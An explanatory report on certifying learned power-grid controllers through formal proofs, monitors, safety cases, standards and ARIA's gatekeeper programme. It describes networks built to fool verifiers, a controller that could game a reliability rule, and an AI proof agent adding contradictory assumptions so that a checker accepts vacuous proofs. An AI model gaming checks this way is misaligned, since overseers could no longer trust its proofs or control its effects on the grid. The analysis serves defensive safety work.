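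Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to break certified claims about image classifiers. A mixed-integer verifier had certified that no small change to certain images would alter their classification. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification, and then added tiny random changes until rounding error altered it. They tried 64 images with five ways of running the networks and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later found violations for unaltered test images too.

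Rounding errors of this size hardly matter for a proof that leaves a few megawatts of margin. Jia and Rinard warn, however, that a network can amplify rounding errors, so a margin alone is not a guarantee. To justify the margin, someone has to bound the errors of the particular program that will run. A verifier can do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Alternatively, the designer can restrict weights and signals to a coarse set of values, so that the program can remove the rounding error completely. The designer then has to verify this coarser network, since a proof for the original may not apply to it.

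The risk is greater when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An honest supplier is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but an operator who accepts an outside network because it passed verification has to consider that the supplier may have built one deliberately.

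The verifier may also have analysed a different function from the one the controller runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers usually read a copy of the network translated into a format called ONNX. The ONNX documentation doesn't formally define what each operation does, and it describes convolution, a common type of layer, in a single sentence. Separate code converts physical measurements into the network's inputs. If that code subtracts 60 Hz on a 50 Hz grid, the controller will be useless even though the proof about the network is still correct.

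A small independent program can check the verifier's work. For the earlier example network with the limit y ≤ 1.2, the verifier split the range of demand at d = 1. The certificate for the lower half lists y = d, d ≤ 1 and the supposed violation y > 1.2, which cannot all be true. A checker only has to confirm, using exact fractions, that each piece contains such a contradiction and that the pieces cover the whole range. Developers of the verifier Marabou have added certificates of this kind to its output. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. Such a checker removes the need to trust a large verifier, but it cannot show whether the installed network is the one in the certificate.

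Size is less of an obstacle for grid controllers than for language models. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what formal verification tools can handle. The household controllers in the Oxford study have fewer than 200 parameters each.

### Keeping a certificate valid

Retraining changes the function that the proof covers, and a new power line changes the model. Starting the proof again each time may take hours, but much of the old work is often reusable:

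- If the old network never exceeds 92 MW, and the verifier shows that the new one differs from it by at most 5 MW, the new one stays within 97 MW. A limit of 100 MW still holds.
- The verifier can keep the way it divided the inputs last time, recompute the bounds for each piece, and divide further only where the proof now fails.
- In an assume-guarantee proof, engineers need to recheck only the parts whose software or assumptions have changed. A new line may affect the assumptions of a few neighbouring controllers and leave the others alone.

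All of this depends on someone noticing the change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system for signs that its model is wrong, and approving it only for a fixed term. When the term ends, the system would move to a safe mode unless someone had verified it again.

A monitor can compare each prediction with the next measurement. Suppose the model predicts 49.95 Hz, the meter reads 49.90 Hz, and the proof assumes a combined prediction and measurement error of at most 0.02 Hz. The difference is 0.05 Hz, so at least one assumption has failed, and the monitor can switch to droop control. The backup needs a proof with weaker assumptions, or the same failure could invalidate its guarantee.

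Such a monitor detects an error only when the error affects current behaviour. A relay with the wrong trip setting behaves like a correct one until the voltage or frequency reaches that setting. Years of accurate predictions near 50 Hz are therefore weak evidence of which generators will stay connected at 49 Hz, and the monitor detects the error only after the generators have disconnected.

### Guarantees from data

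When nobody can justify a hard bound, past data can supply a statistical one. Conformal prediction takes n past errors, sorts them from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

(n + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up

Past forecast errors can be used to set a bound that the next error exceeds with a probability of at most α. With 999 past errors and α = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest error. This holds if the old errors and the new one are equally likely to come in any order, because the new one is then equally likely to take any of 1,000 places in the ranking, and only ten of those are above the 990th value. The rule works for any forecasting model, though a bad model gets a wide bound. If an engineer then proves a controller safe for every error within the bound, the safety guarantee holds with at least 99% probability for one forecast.

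Scenario methods use samples to choose a setting. An operator might hold enough reserve to cover the largest of 999 sampled shortfalls. By the same ranking argument, the next shortfall exceeds it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. For a convex problem with d adjustable quantities and N independent samples, the probability that a new case breaks the limits is on average at most

d/(N + 1)

Choosing outputs for 20 plants therefore takes 19,999 samples to reach the same reliability. This bound does not apply to training a neural network, because the training problem is not convex and adjusts far more quantities. Testing a frozen network on fresh samples gives the 3/n bound instead.

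These methods assume that future cases resemble past ones, which is often untrue of grids. Errors tend to be large together on stormy days, and new solar plants change the pattern from one summer to the next. The 1% is also an average, and the failure rate in storms may be far higher. Bounding very small probabilities requires long records, since a conformal bound at 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 past cases. Operators have plenty of data on ordinary forecast errors, so statistical bounds suit those well, but they are poorly suited to the joint failures that cause blackouts.

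### Can anyone prove something about a physical system?

Some critics think these conditions rule out the whole idea. Heitzig, in the mailing-list thread *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics and engineering* (2024), writes that it seems impossible to prove anything about the real world, because a proof always concerns a formal model and every model is wrong to some extent. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

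Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then audit the assumptions, and software can monitor some of them. They also say that the guarantee should reflect doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

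(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. For this formula to give 99% over a year, ε has to be below about 3 in 10 billion, which nobody could establish by measurement.

The formula treats every second as a new chance for the model to be wrong, but many equipment errors are there from the start. A relay with the wrong setting in January usually still has it in December. If the chance of such an error is 1%, and nothing else can go wrong, the guarantee holds for the whole year with 99% probability. Auditing is most useful against this kind of error, because one inspection can remove it for a long time.

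The reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is less convincing as a comparison with testing. A trial on a live grid also assumes that the future will resemble the past, but it includes the real relays and inverters, whatever their settings, while a proof includes only what someone has put into the model. However, the trial covers only the conditions that happen to occur during it.

The case for proofs about grids is strongest on the physics. In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that engineering fields already have formal models and design rules backed by extensive experiments. The swing equation and the power-flow equations are good examples, and the physics they describe is far simpler than the human bodies and online audiences in Dickson's hardest cases. A proof for primary response also has to cover only about 30 seconds, so a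 guarantee over a short period may be enough. In a programme thesis updated in May 2026, ARIA still lists balancing an energy grid among the areas where it might demonstrate quantitative guarantees.

The critics' strongest argument concerns the equipment. A proof that assumes the equipment has the required protection settings can start from a false premise, as the Iberian blackout showed. An inspector could have checked that premise if it had been written down, but only by visiting the plants or testing their relays.

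*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) answers an older version of the objection. Fetzer had argued that properties proved of an abstract program cannot be guaranteed for the same program on a physical computer. Paulson thinks this argument works only against someone who believes verification can replace testing. On a grid, a proof can make testing more useful by identifying which facts about the equipment the guarantee depends on. If the guarantee requires inverters to stay connected down to 49 Hz, engineers can test each type of inverter in a laboratory on a simulated 49 Hz supply, without waiting for the real grid's frequency to fall that low.

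## What it would take to certify a learned controller

Even a complete proof does not put a controller into service. Other people have to accept it first, and the process has four steps:

- *Verification* shows that a model of the controller and the grid meets the specification. The supplier does this, or a laboratory that the supplier hires.
- *Validation* shows that the model resembles the real grid and that the specification expresses what the operator needs. It depends on data that mostly belong to the grid operator and the plant owners.
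- *Certification* is a written statement by an independent body that the evidence meets a published standard.
- *Approval to operate* is the decision to switch the controller on. The organisation that answers for the consequences makes it, usually the system operator. Regulators normally approve the rules for such decisions, not each device.

A new generator in Europe can go through four approvals. The manufacturer can get a certificate for a type of inverter from an accredited body. The network operator then gives permission in stages, first to energise the plant, then to generate for a limited time while tests continue, and finally to operate permanently.

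Control-room software has no established certification route. NERC certifies the organisations that run balancing areas and their control-room staff, but not the program that calculates the raise and lower signals. An operator replacing that program with a neural network would have to decide largely alone what evidence is enough.

### A safety case for one controller

A safety case is a structured argument that supports one top claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with evidence. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore platforms already have to write safety cases.

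Suppose a neural network takes over secondary control in one balancing area. Every four seconds it sends raise or lower signals to 20 plants. A monitor can return control to the old hand-written program, as in a Simplex design. The top claim is:

*Whatever the network outputs, the area can bring its control error back to zero within 15 minutes of losing any single power station.*

The 15-minute limit comes from BAL-002, a NERC standard. BAL-002 is slightly weaker than a requirement to return to zero error, because an area that was already short of generation only has to return to its earlier error. A controller trained on that rule could learn to keep the area slightly short all the time, since this makes the target easier to reach.

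Suppose the largest power station produces 1,000 MW and is not one of the 20. The 20 plants can together raise their output by 100 MW a minute, and a minute passes before they start. In 15 minutes the backup program can then add 100 × 14 = 1,400 MW. If the area is already short by S when the station trips, the claim requires

S + 1,000 ≤ 1,400

so S may be at most 400 MW. If S can grow by at most 10 MW in one four-second cycle, the monitor has to take control away from the network at 390 MW. It also has to keep at least S + 1,000 MW of spare capacity in the 20 plants. Otherwise the network could use up that capacity and leave the backup with nothing to add. (A real case would also need a bound on how much demand can change during the 15 minutes.)

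| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The 15-minute rule and the list of losses cover what matters | Review by operators; a search for loopholes | System operator, regulator |
| The monitor takes over in time | A machine-checked proof about a short program | Supplier, independent checker |
| The backup succeeds from every state that the monitor allows | A proof on a model; years of operating records | Supplier, system operator |
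| The plants deliver 100 MW a minute, starting within a minute | Tests of each plant; records of past signals | Plant owners |
| The measurements are accurate and recent | Independent meters; time stamps | System operator |
| The installed program is the one that passed | A digital signature; a separate computer for the monitor | Supplier, system operator |
| Every relevant change leads to a review | Change-control records | System operator |

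As with other runtime checks, the supplier can retrain the network without a new proof, although the backup would take over more often if the new network were worse.

The fourth sub-claim, about the plants, is the weakest. If each of the 20 plants can change its output by 5 MW a minute and six do not respond, perhaps because their staff have switched them to manual control, the total falls to 70 MW a minute. The backup can add only 980 MW in the time available, less than the largest loss. The top claim is then false even when the area starts with no shortfall, although every proof in the table is still correct.

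Past records are weak evidence here because the signals are usually small and seldom require every plant to respond at its full rate at once. But the operator can test that case on a quiet night at modest cost. The monitor can also compare each plant's response with its signal and count only the plants that follow it. If those plants together provide 90 MW a minute, the permitted shortfall falls from 400 to 260 MW.

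The fifth sub-claim needs almost as much attention, because the network, the monitor and the backup may all use the same meters. If a border-flow meter freezes, all three will get readings that show the area as balanced.

### The rules as they stand

Four sets of rules or guidance would bear on this controller, depending on where it runs. None of them demands a formal proof.

| Rules | What they mainly ask for | What follows when a model is retrained |
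|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and the ISO/IEC documents on AI | A documented development process with tests; proof is one recommended technique | The organisation analyses the effects of the change and repeats the checks it touches |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A documented process, and tests against thresholds set in advance | A new assessment if the change is substantial, unless the supplier planned and documented it at the start |
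| North American reliability standards | Results in operation, and control over access and changes to critical computers | The change goes through the same controls as any other software change |
| Ofgem's guidance on AI | Voluntary good practice | The company handles it within its own risk management |

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It defines four integrity levels. At the third, a function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by testing would take 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. The standard therefore relies mainly on how engineers specify, write, review and test the software. Its tables recommend formal proof most strongly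 at the fourth level. The current text, IEC (2010), also sets requirements for any organisation that modifies safety-related software.

Neural networks fit this scheme badly, because a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence as a way to correct faults, and advises against it at every level but the lowest. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which was planned for publication on 7 September 2026, instead sorts software into three classes. Engineers can assess class I software with existing methods, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet.

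In the drafts from BSI, the British standards body, part 1 of the new edition applies to class I, and to class II when combined with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 3 also lists class III, so the drafts did not yet agree on the hardest cases.

The separate specification is also unfinished. The part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to its standards catalogue entry. The published document is a 2024 technical report of the same title, which Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, describes as guidance, not mandatory requirements.

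*Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for part 1 of the specification, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from an AI system guarded by a conventional safety function. The controller in the safety case falls into the second category. Its monitor and backup are ordinary software, so a certifier could assess them with long-established methods. Grid operators generally have no duty to apply IEC 61508 to control-room programs, but they can ask a supplier to do so.

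**The EU AI Act** counts an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity, gas, water or heating supply, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027.

It is debatable whether a learned frequency controller is a safety component. The definition in the 2024 text includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover it. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these components as ones that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A grid cannot function without secondary control, so the controller may not fit that description. A supplier might also argue that the network in the safety case endangers nobody, because the monitor overrides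 it.

If the Act applies, the supplier needs a risk-management system, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a way for a person to intervene. For a controller that acts every four seconds, the person could intervene by pressing a button that switches to the backup. The supplier must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. For critical infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own compliance, so the Act does not require the independent check that would benefit the safety case most.

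North American reliability standards mostly measure results. BAL-002 applies in the same way whether a neural network, a conventional program or a person adjusts the plants' output. Operators can therefore use a learned controller, but they discover a failure only after it happens. The cybersecurity standards cover the software itself, with requirements for access control, change management and vulnerability assessment. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a lawyers' guide, warns that these requirements may be hard to meet if a supplier updates a model frequently or the model runs with little human oversight. In the safety case, a monitor on a separate computer would rarely change, but the operator would still have to authorise and document each new version of the neural network.

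According to the guide, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry and planned a workshop for October. In September, New York ordered an inventory of AI uses. Commenting on an industry project on AI risk, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, expressed interest but set no requirement, saying that understanding potential applications can help in seeing the benefits and reducing the risks.

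Binding rules can come quickly once regulators see a threat, as they have with AI data centres, whose demand can change suddenly. NERC set up a task force on such large loads in August 2024. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which enforces NERC's standards, ordered NERC to propose mandatory ones by the end of the year. NERC filed its proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). That took 27 months, with disturbances in Virginia and Texas as evidence. Learned controllers have caused no such events, so a standard for them would probably take longer.

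Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in May 2025. It covers governance, risk assessment and staff skills, and recommends good practice without adding licence conditions. Existing duties still apply, whatever software a company uses. For example, the owner of a battery with a learned controller has to meet the technical rules for connecting to the grid.

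### EPRI's attempt at a common method

With no standard for AI in grid operations, each utility has to invent its own assessment. On 6 August 2026 EPRI announced SAFERai.power, a project to develop a shared assessment. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, lists 28 founding members. Most are utilities, such as Duke Energy, Exelon and the Tennessee Valley Authority. The others include Microsoft, NVIDIA, NERC and the large grid operators PJM and MISO. The announcement also mentions regulators, but neither FERC nor any state commission is on the list. The president of the state commissioners' association did endorse the effort, according to T&D World.

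EPRI's *SAFERai.power* promises a framework of risks and failure modes, templates for evidence, and an open-source assessment tool. The central template, the AI System Risk File, records what a system is for, where its data came from, what it can and cannot do, who oversees it, how it performed in tests, how the utility will monitor it, and which changes require a new assessment. Large members pay $40,000 a year for two years and small ones $15,000, and each contributes about 80 hours of expert time.

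Two of EPRI's design choices suit learned controllers. Its method treats autonomy as a scale, from advice through supervised action to "guarded autonomy" and exceptional autonomous use, and calls for stronger safeguards as a system gains authority to change equipment. It also separates the supplier's evidence from the utility's, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. In the safety case above, the supplier can prove that the monitor works but cannot know how many plants are under manual control.

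EPRI's list of evidence includes verification and validation, but it has not yet said how much of either a closed-loop controller would need, or whether a proof could replace some of the tests. The templates for safety and reliability cases are due in months 13 to 18 of the project, and the full toolkit is due in 2028. EPRI also says the framework will not replace existing standards or laws. A completed risk file would therefore help an operator reach a decision, but no regulator has promised to accept one.

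### ARIA's gatekeeper

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to produce the strongest kind of evidence. ARIA gave it £59 million in 2024 to show that AI could run critical systems with quantitative guarantees. The original thesis from ARIA calls the proposed safeguard a *gatekeeper*. It works in stages:

1. AI systems and human experts build a mathematical model of the part of the world that matters, and people audit it.
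2. They write a specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.
3. A learned controller is trained in a form that makes it easier to verify.
4. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model, and produces a certificate.
5. A simple checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
6. In operation, a monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong, and a backup controller takes over when the check on the main one fails.

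The checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that searches for it. As an example of a specification, the thesis gives a limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This limit would be too weak for a grid. A frequency controller that ignored the loss of a power station would pass, because doing nothing leads to the same blackout. The comparison would have to be with the existing controller.

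Dalrymple, who designed the programme, argued that grids were a good candidate because operators do not know exactly how close they are to a blackout and so keep expensive margins. In its August 2024 call for applications, ARIA listed seven criteria for a suitable field. Balancing meets most of them:

| Criterion | How balancing fares |
|---|---|
| Problems range from simple to complex | Met: researchers have test grids from a few buses to thousands |
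| Known in principle, with good measurements | Partly met: the equations are standard, but manufacturers often keep inverter software secret, and data on small generators are poor |
| Predictable in principle | Met for the first seconds after a loss; doubtful in a cascade, where a slight difference in voltage can decide whether the next plant trips |
| A need for high trust | Met |
| No biased data, or a plan to deal with it | Met for physical measurements; less clear for decisions about whom to disconnect |
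| A total value of billions of pounds | Plausible |
| An existing method to compare with | Met: droop control, generation control and OPF solvers |

The sixth criterion depends on what a learned controller adds. A saving of £100 million a year for 20 years is worth about £1.4 billion today at a discount rate of 3.5%. NESO saved more than £100 million in one year just by reassessing its inertia requirement. Some of the value therefore comes from better analysis, and only savings beyond that would justify the cost of certifying a neural network.

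ARIA planned two phases. The first offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to study users' needs, write models and specifications by hand, and find a route to deployment. The second was to give a few teams more than £8 million to build working products. The most ambitious goal was to have an operator using one by 2028. SAGEflex, the first-phase project on home batteries and heat pumps, ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford. Its published training method has been tested but has no formal guarantee.

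### The turn to cybersecurity

In November 2025, before any grid project reached the second phase, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have spent £18 million on specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its help, and that it would probably have selected no team.

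ARIA next dropped the second phase for physical systems, announcing in 2026 that it would not hold the planned call and that its applications would concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions. By May, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser.

ARIA's stated reasons concern AI in general more than grids. The applications were meant to show a safer way to use powerful AI than open access through a chat interface. This plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might withhold high-risk models from the public, which ARIA concluded rapid progress had disproved. ARIA's revised thesis adds that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Meanwhile, AI was making cyberattacks easier. Dalrymple also pointed out that results come faster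 in information technology.

The new focus is verified software, which ARIA's 2024 call for applications had deliberately excluded because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. By November 2026 ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, to be written in eight-week cycles and attacked by a separate team. Grids may still benefit. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for the internet connections that critical infrastructure now uses, and the safety case above depends on measurements sent over such connections.

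The cancellation is not evidence that verified grid control is infeasible. ARIA did not report that its energy work had failed, and it never ran the second phase that would have tested whether an operator could use the results. The revised thesis still describes a main controller with a monitor and a verified backup as a future application.

But the programme is not evidence of success either, because after two years it had not shown a learned grid controller with a checked guarantee in operation. ARIA now writes that a closed-form proof of stability for a neural network controlling a power grid "may not be tractable", and prefers learned certificates that a small program can check. Dalrymple's remark about faster results elsewhere is also a practical warning, since a funder with a deadline at the end of 2027 had reason to avoid an industry in which validation and approval take years.

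### Which costs AI-written proofs would cut

The revised programme depends on ARIA's argument that fleets of AI agents can produce proofs at a speed and scale that human teams cannot match. ARIA's main historical examples are seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and HACMS, an American research programme that used verified components such as seL4 on real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. These components withstood sustained attack, but the proofs were laborious. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code.

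AI agents could plausibly help with several tasks in certifying grid controllers. An agent can propose thousands of candidate Lyapunov or barrier functions, and if a reliable checker examines each one, a wrong proposal wastes only computing time. Agents can also write a monitor and its proof, repair the proof after a software change, and search a specification for loopholes. Vibecheck, the AI-assisted verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, shows that AI can already speed up work on verification tools.

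ARIA itself cites less direct evidence, a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, a job that would have taken a person between 2 and 17 weeks. That was a programming task with an existing program to imitate, whereas a proof about a grid needs a certificate that may not exist for the controller in question. The number of cases to check also still grows with the number of buses, although an agent may find a certificate that removes the need to check most of them.

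Cheaper proofs would leave the other costs of certification in place. Suppose, with invented figures, that certifying a controller costs £400,000 for proofs, £300,000 for checking the model against real plants, £200,000 for agreeing on the specification and £100,000 for legal work. If AI makes the proofs ten times cheaper, the total falls from £1 million to £640,000. The saving would be a larger share of the total when a supplier certifies a retrained version for the same grid, or many similar controllers, because the plant model and the specification may need little new work.

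ARIA acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. More proofs also mean more assumptions to read. An agent under pressure to succeed may choose an assumption that makes the task trivial. Suppose the model already states that a town's demand is above 120 MW, and the agent adds that it is below 100 MW. No state satisfies both, so any claim about the controller can be proved, and a correct checker will accept the proof. Dalrymple says that proof checkers are much harder for an AI system to fool than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is true of the proof itself, but the checker doesn't test whether the assumptions are realistic. A reviewer can catch contradictory assumptions by asking for one realistic state that satisfies them all.

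Other disputes about specifications, such as how much to pay for a lower risk of blackouts, have no technical answer. ARIA funds research on these disputes by six teams working on law, governance and public choice, and it lists one as studying how to combine different people's safety preferences. Such methods can make a decision fairer, but the operator, the regulator and the public still need time to reach it.

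**Validating the model** requires testing the physical equipment. An AI agent can read years of records and suggest which plants to test first, but someone still has to carry out the tests. Secret inverter software adds to the cost, though another of ARIA's six teams is working on ways to verify a system without revealing its details.

**Liability** does not depend on how hard a proof is to produce. The Mondaq guide treats as an open question whether an AI-driven decision that breaks a reliability standard exposes a company to the same penalties as a human one. NERC's penalty guidelines take account of a company's compliance history, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme. A careful safety case might count in an operator's favour, but it would not shift responsibility to whoever wrote the proof.

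A proof can make liability easier to divide, because it lists what each party has to get right. In the safety case, a contract could make the supplier liable for the monitor, each plant owner for its plant's rate of response, and the system operator for the meters and the specification. If an investigation found six plants under manual control, it would be clear who had not met their obligations. Such a contract would not settle who pays if every party meets its obligations but an event outside the specification, such as the loss of two power stations at once, causes a blackout.
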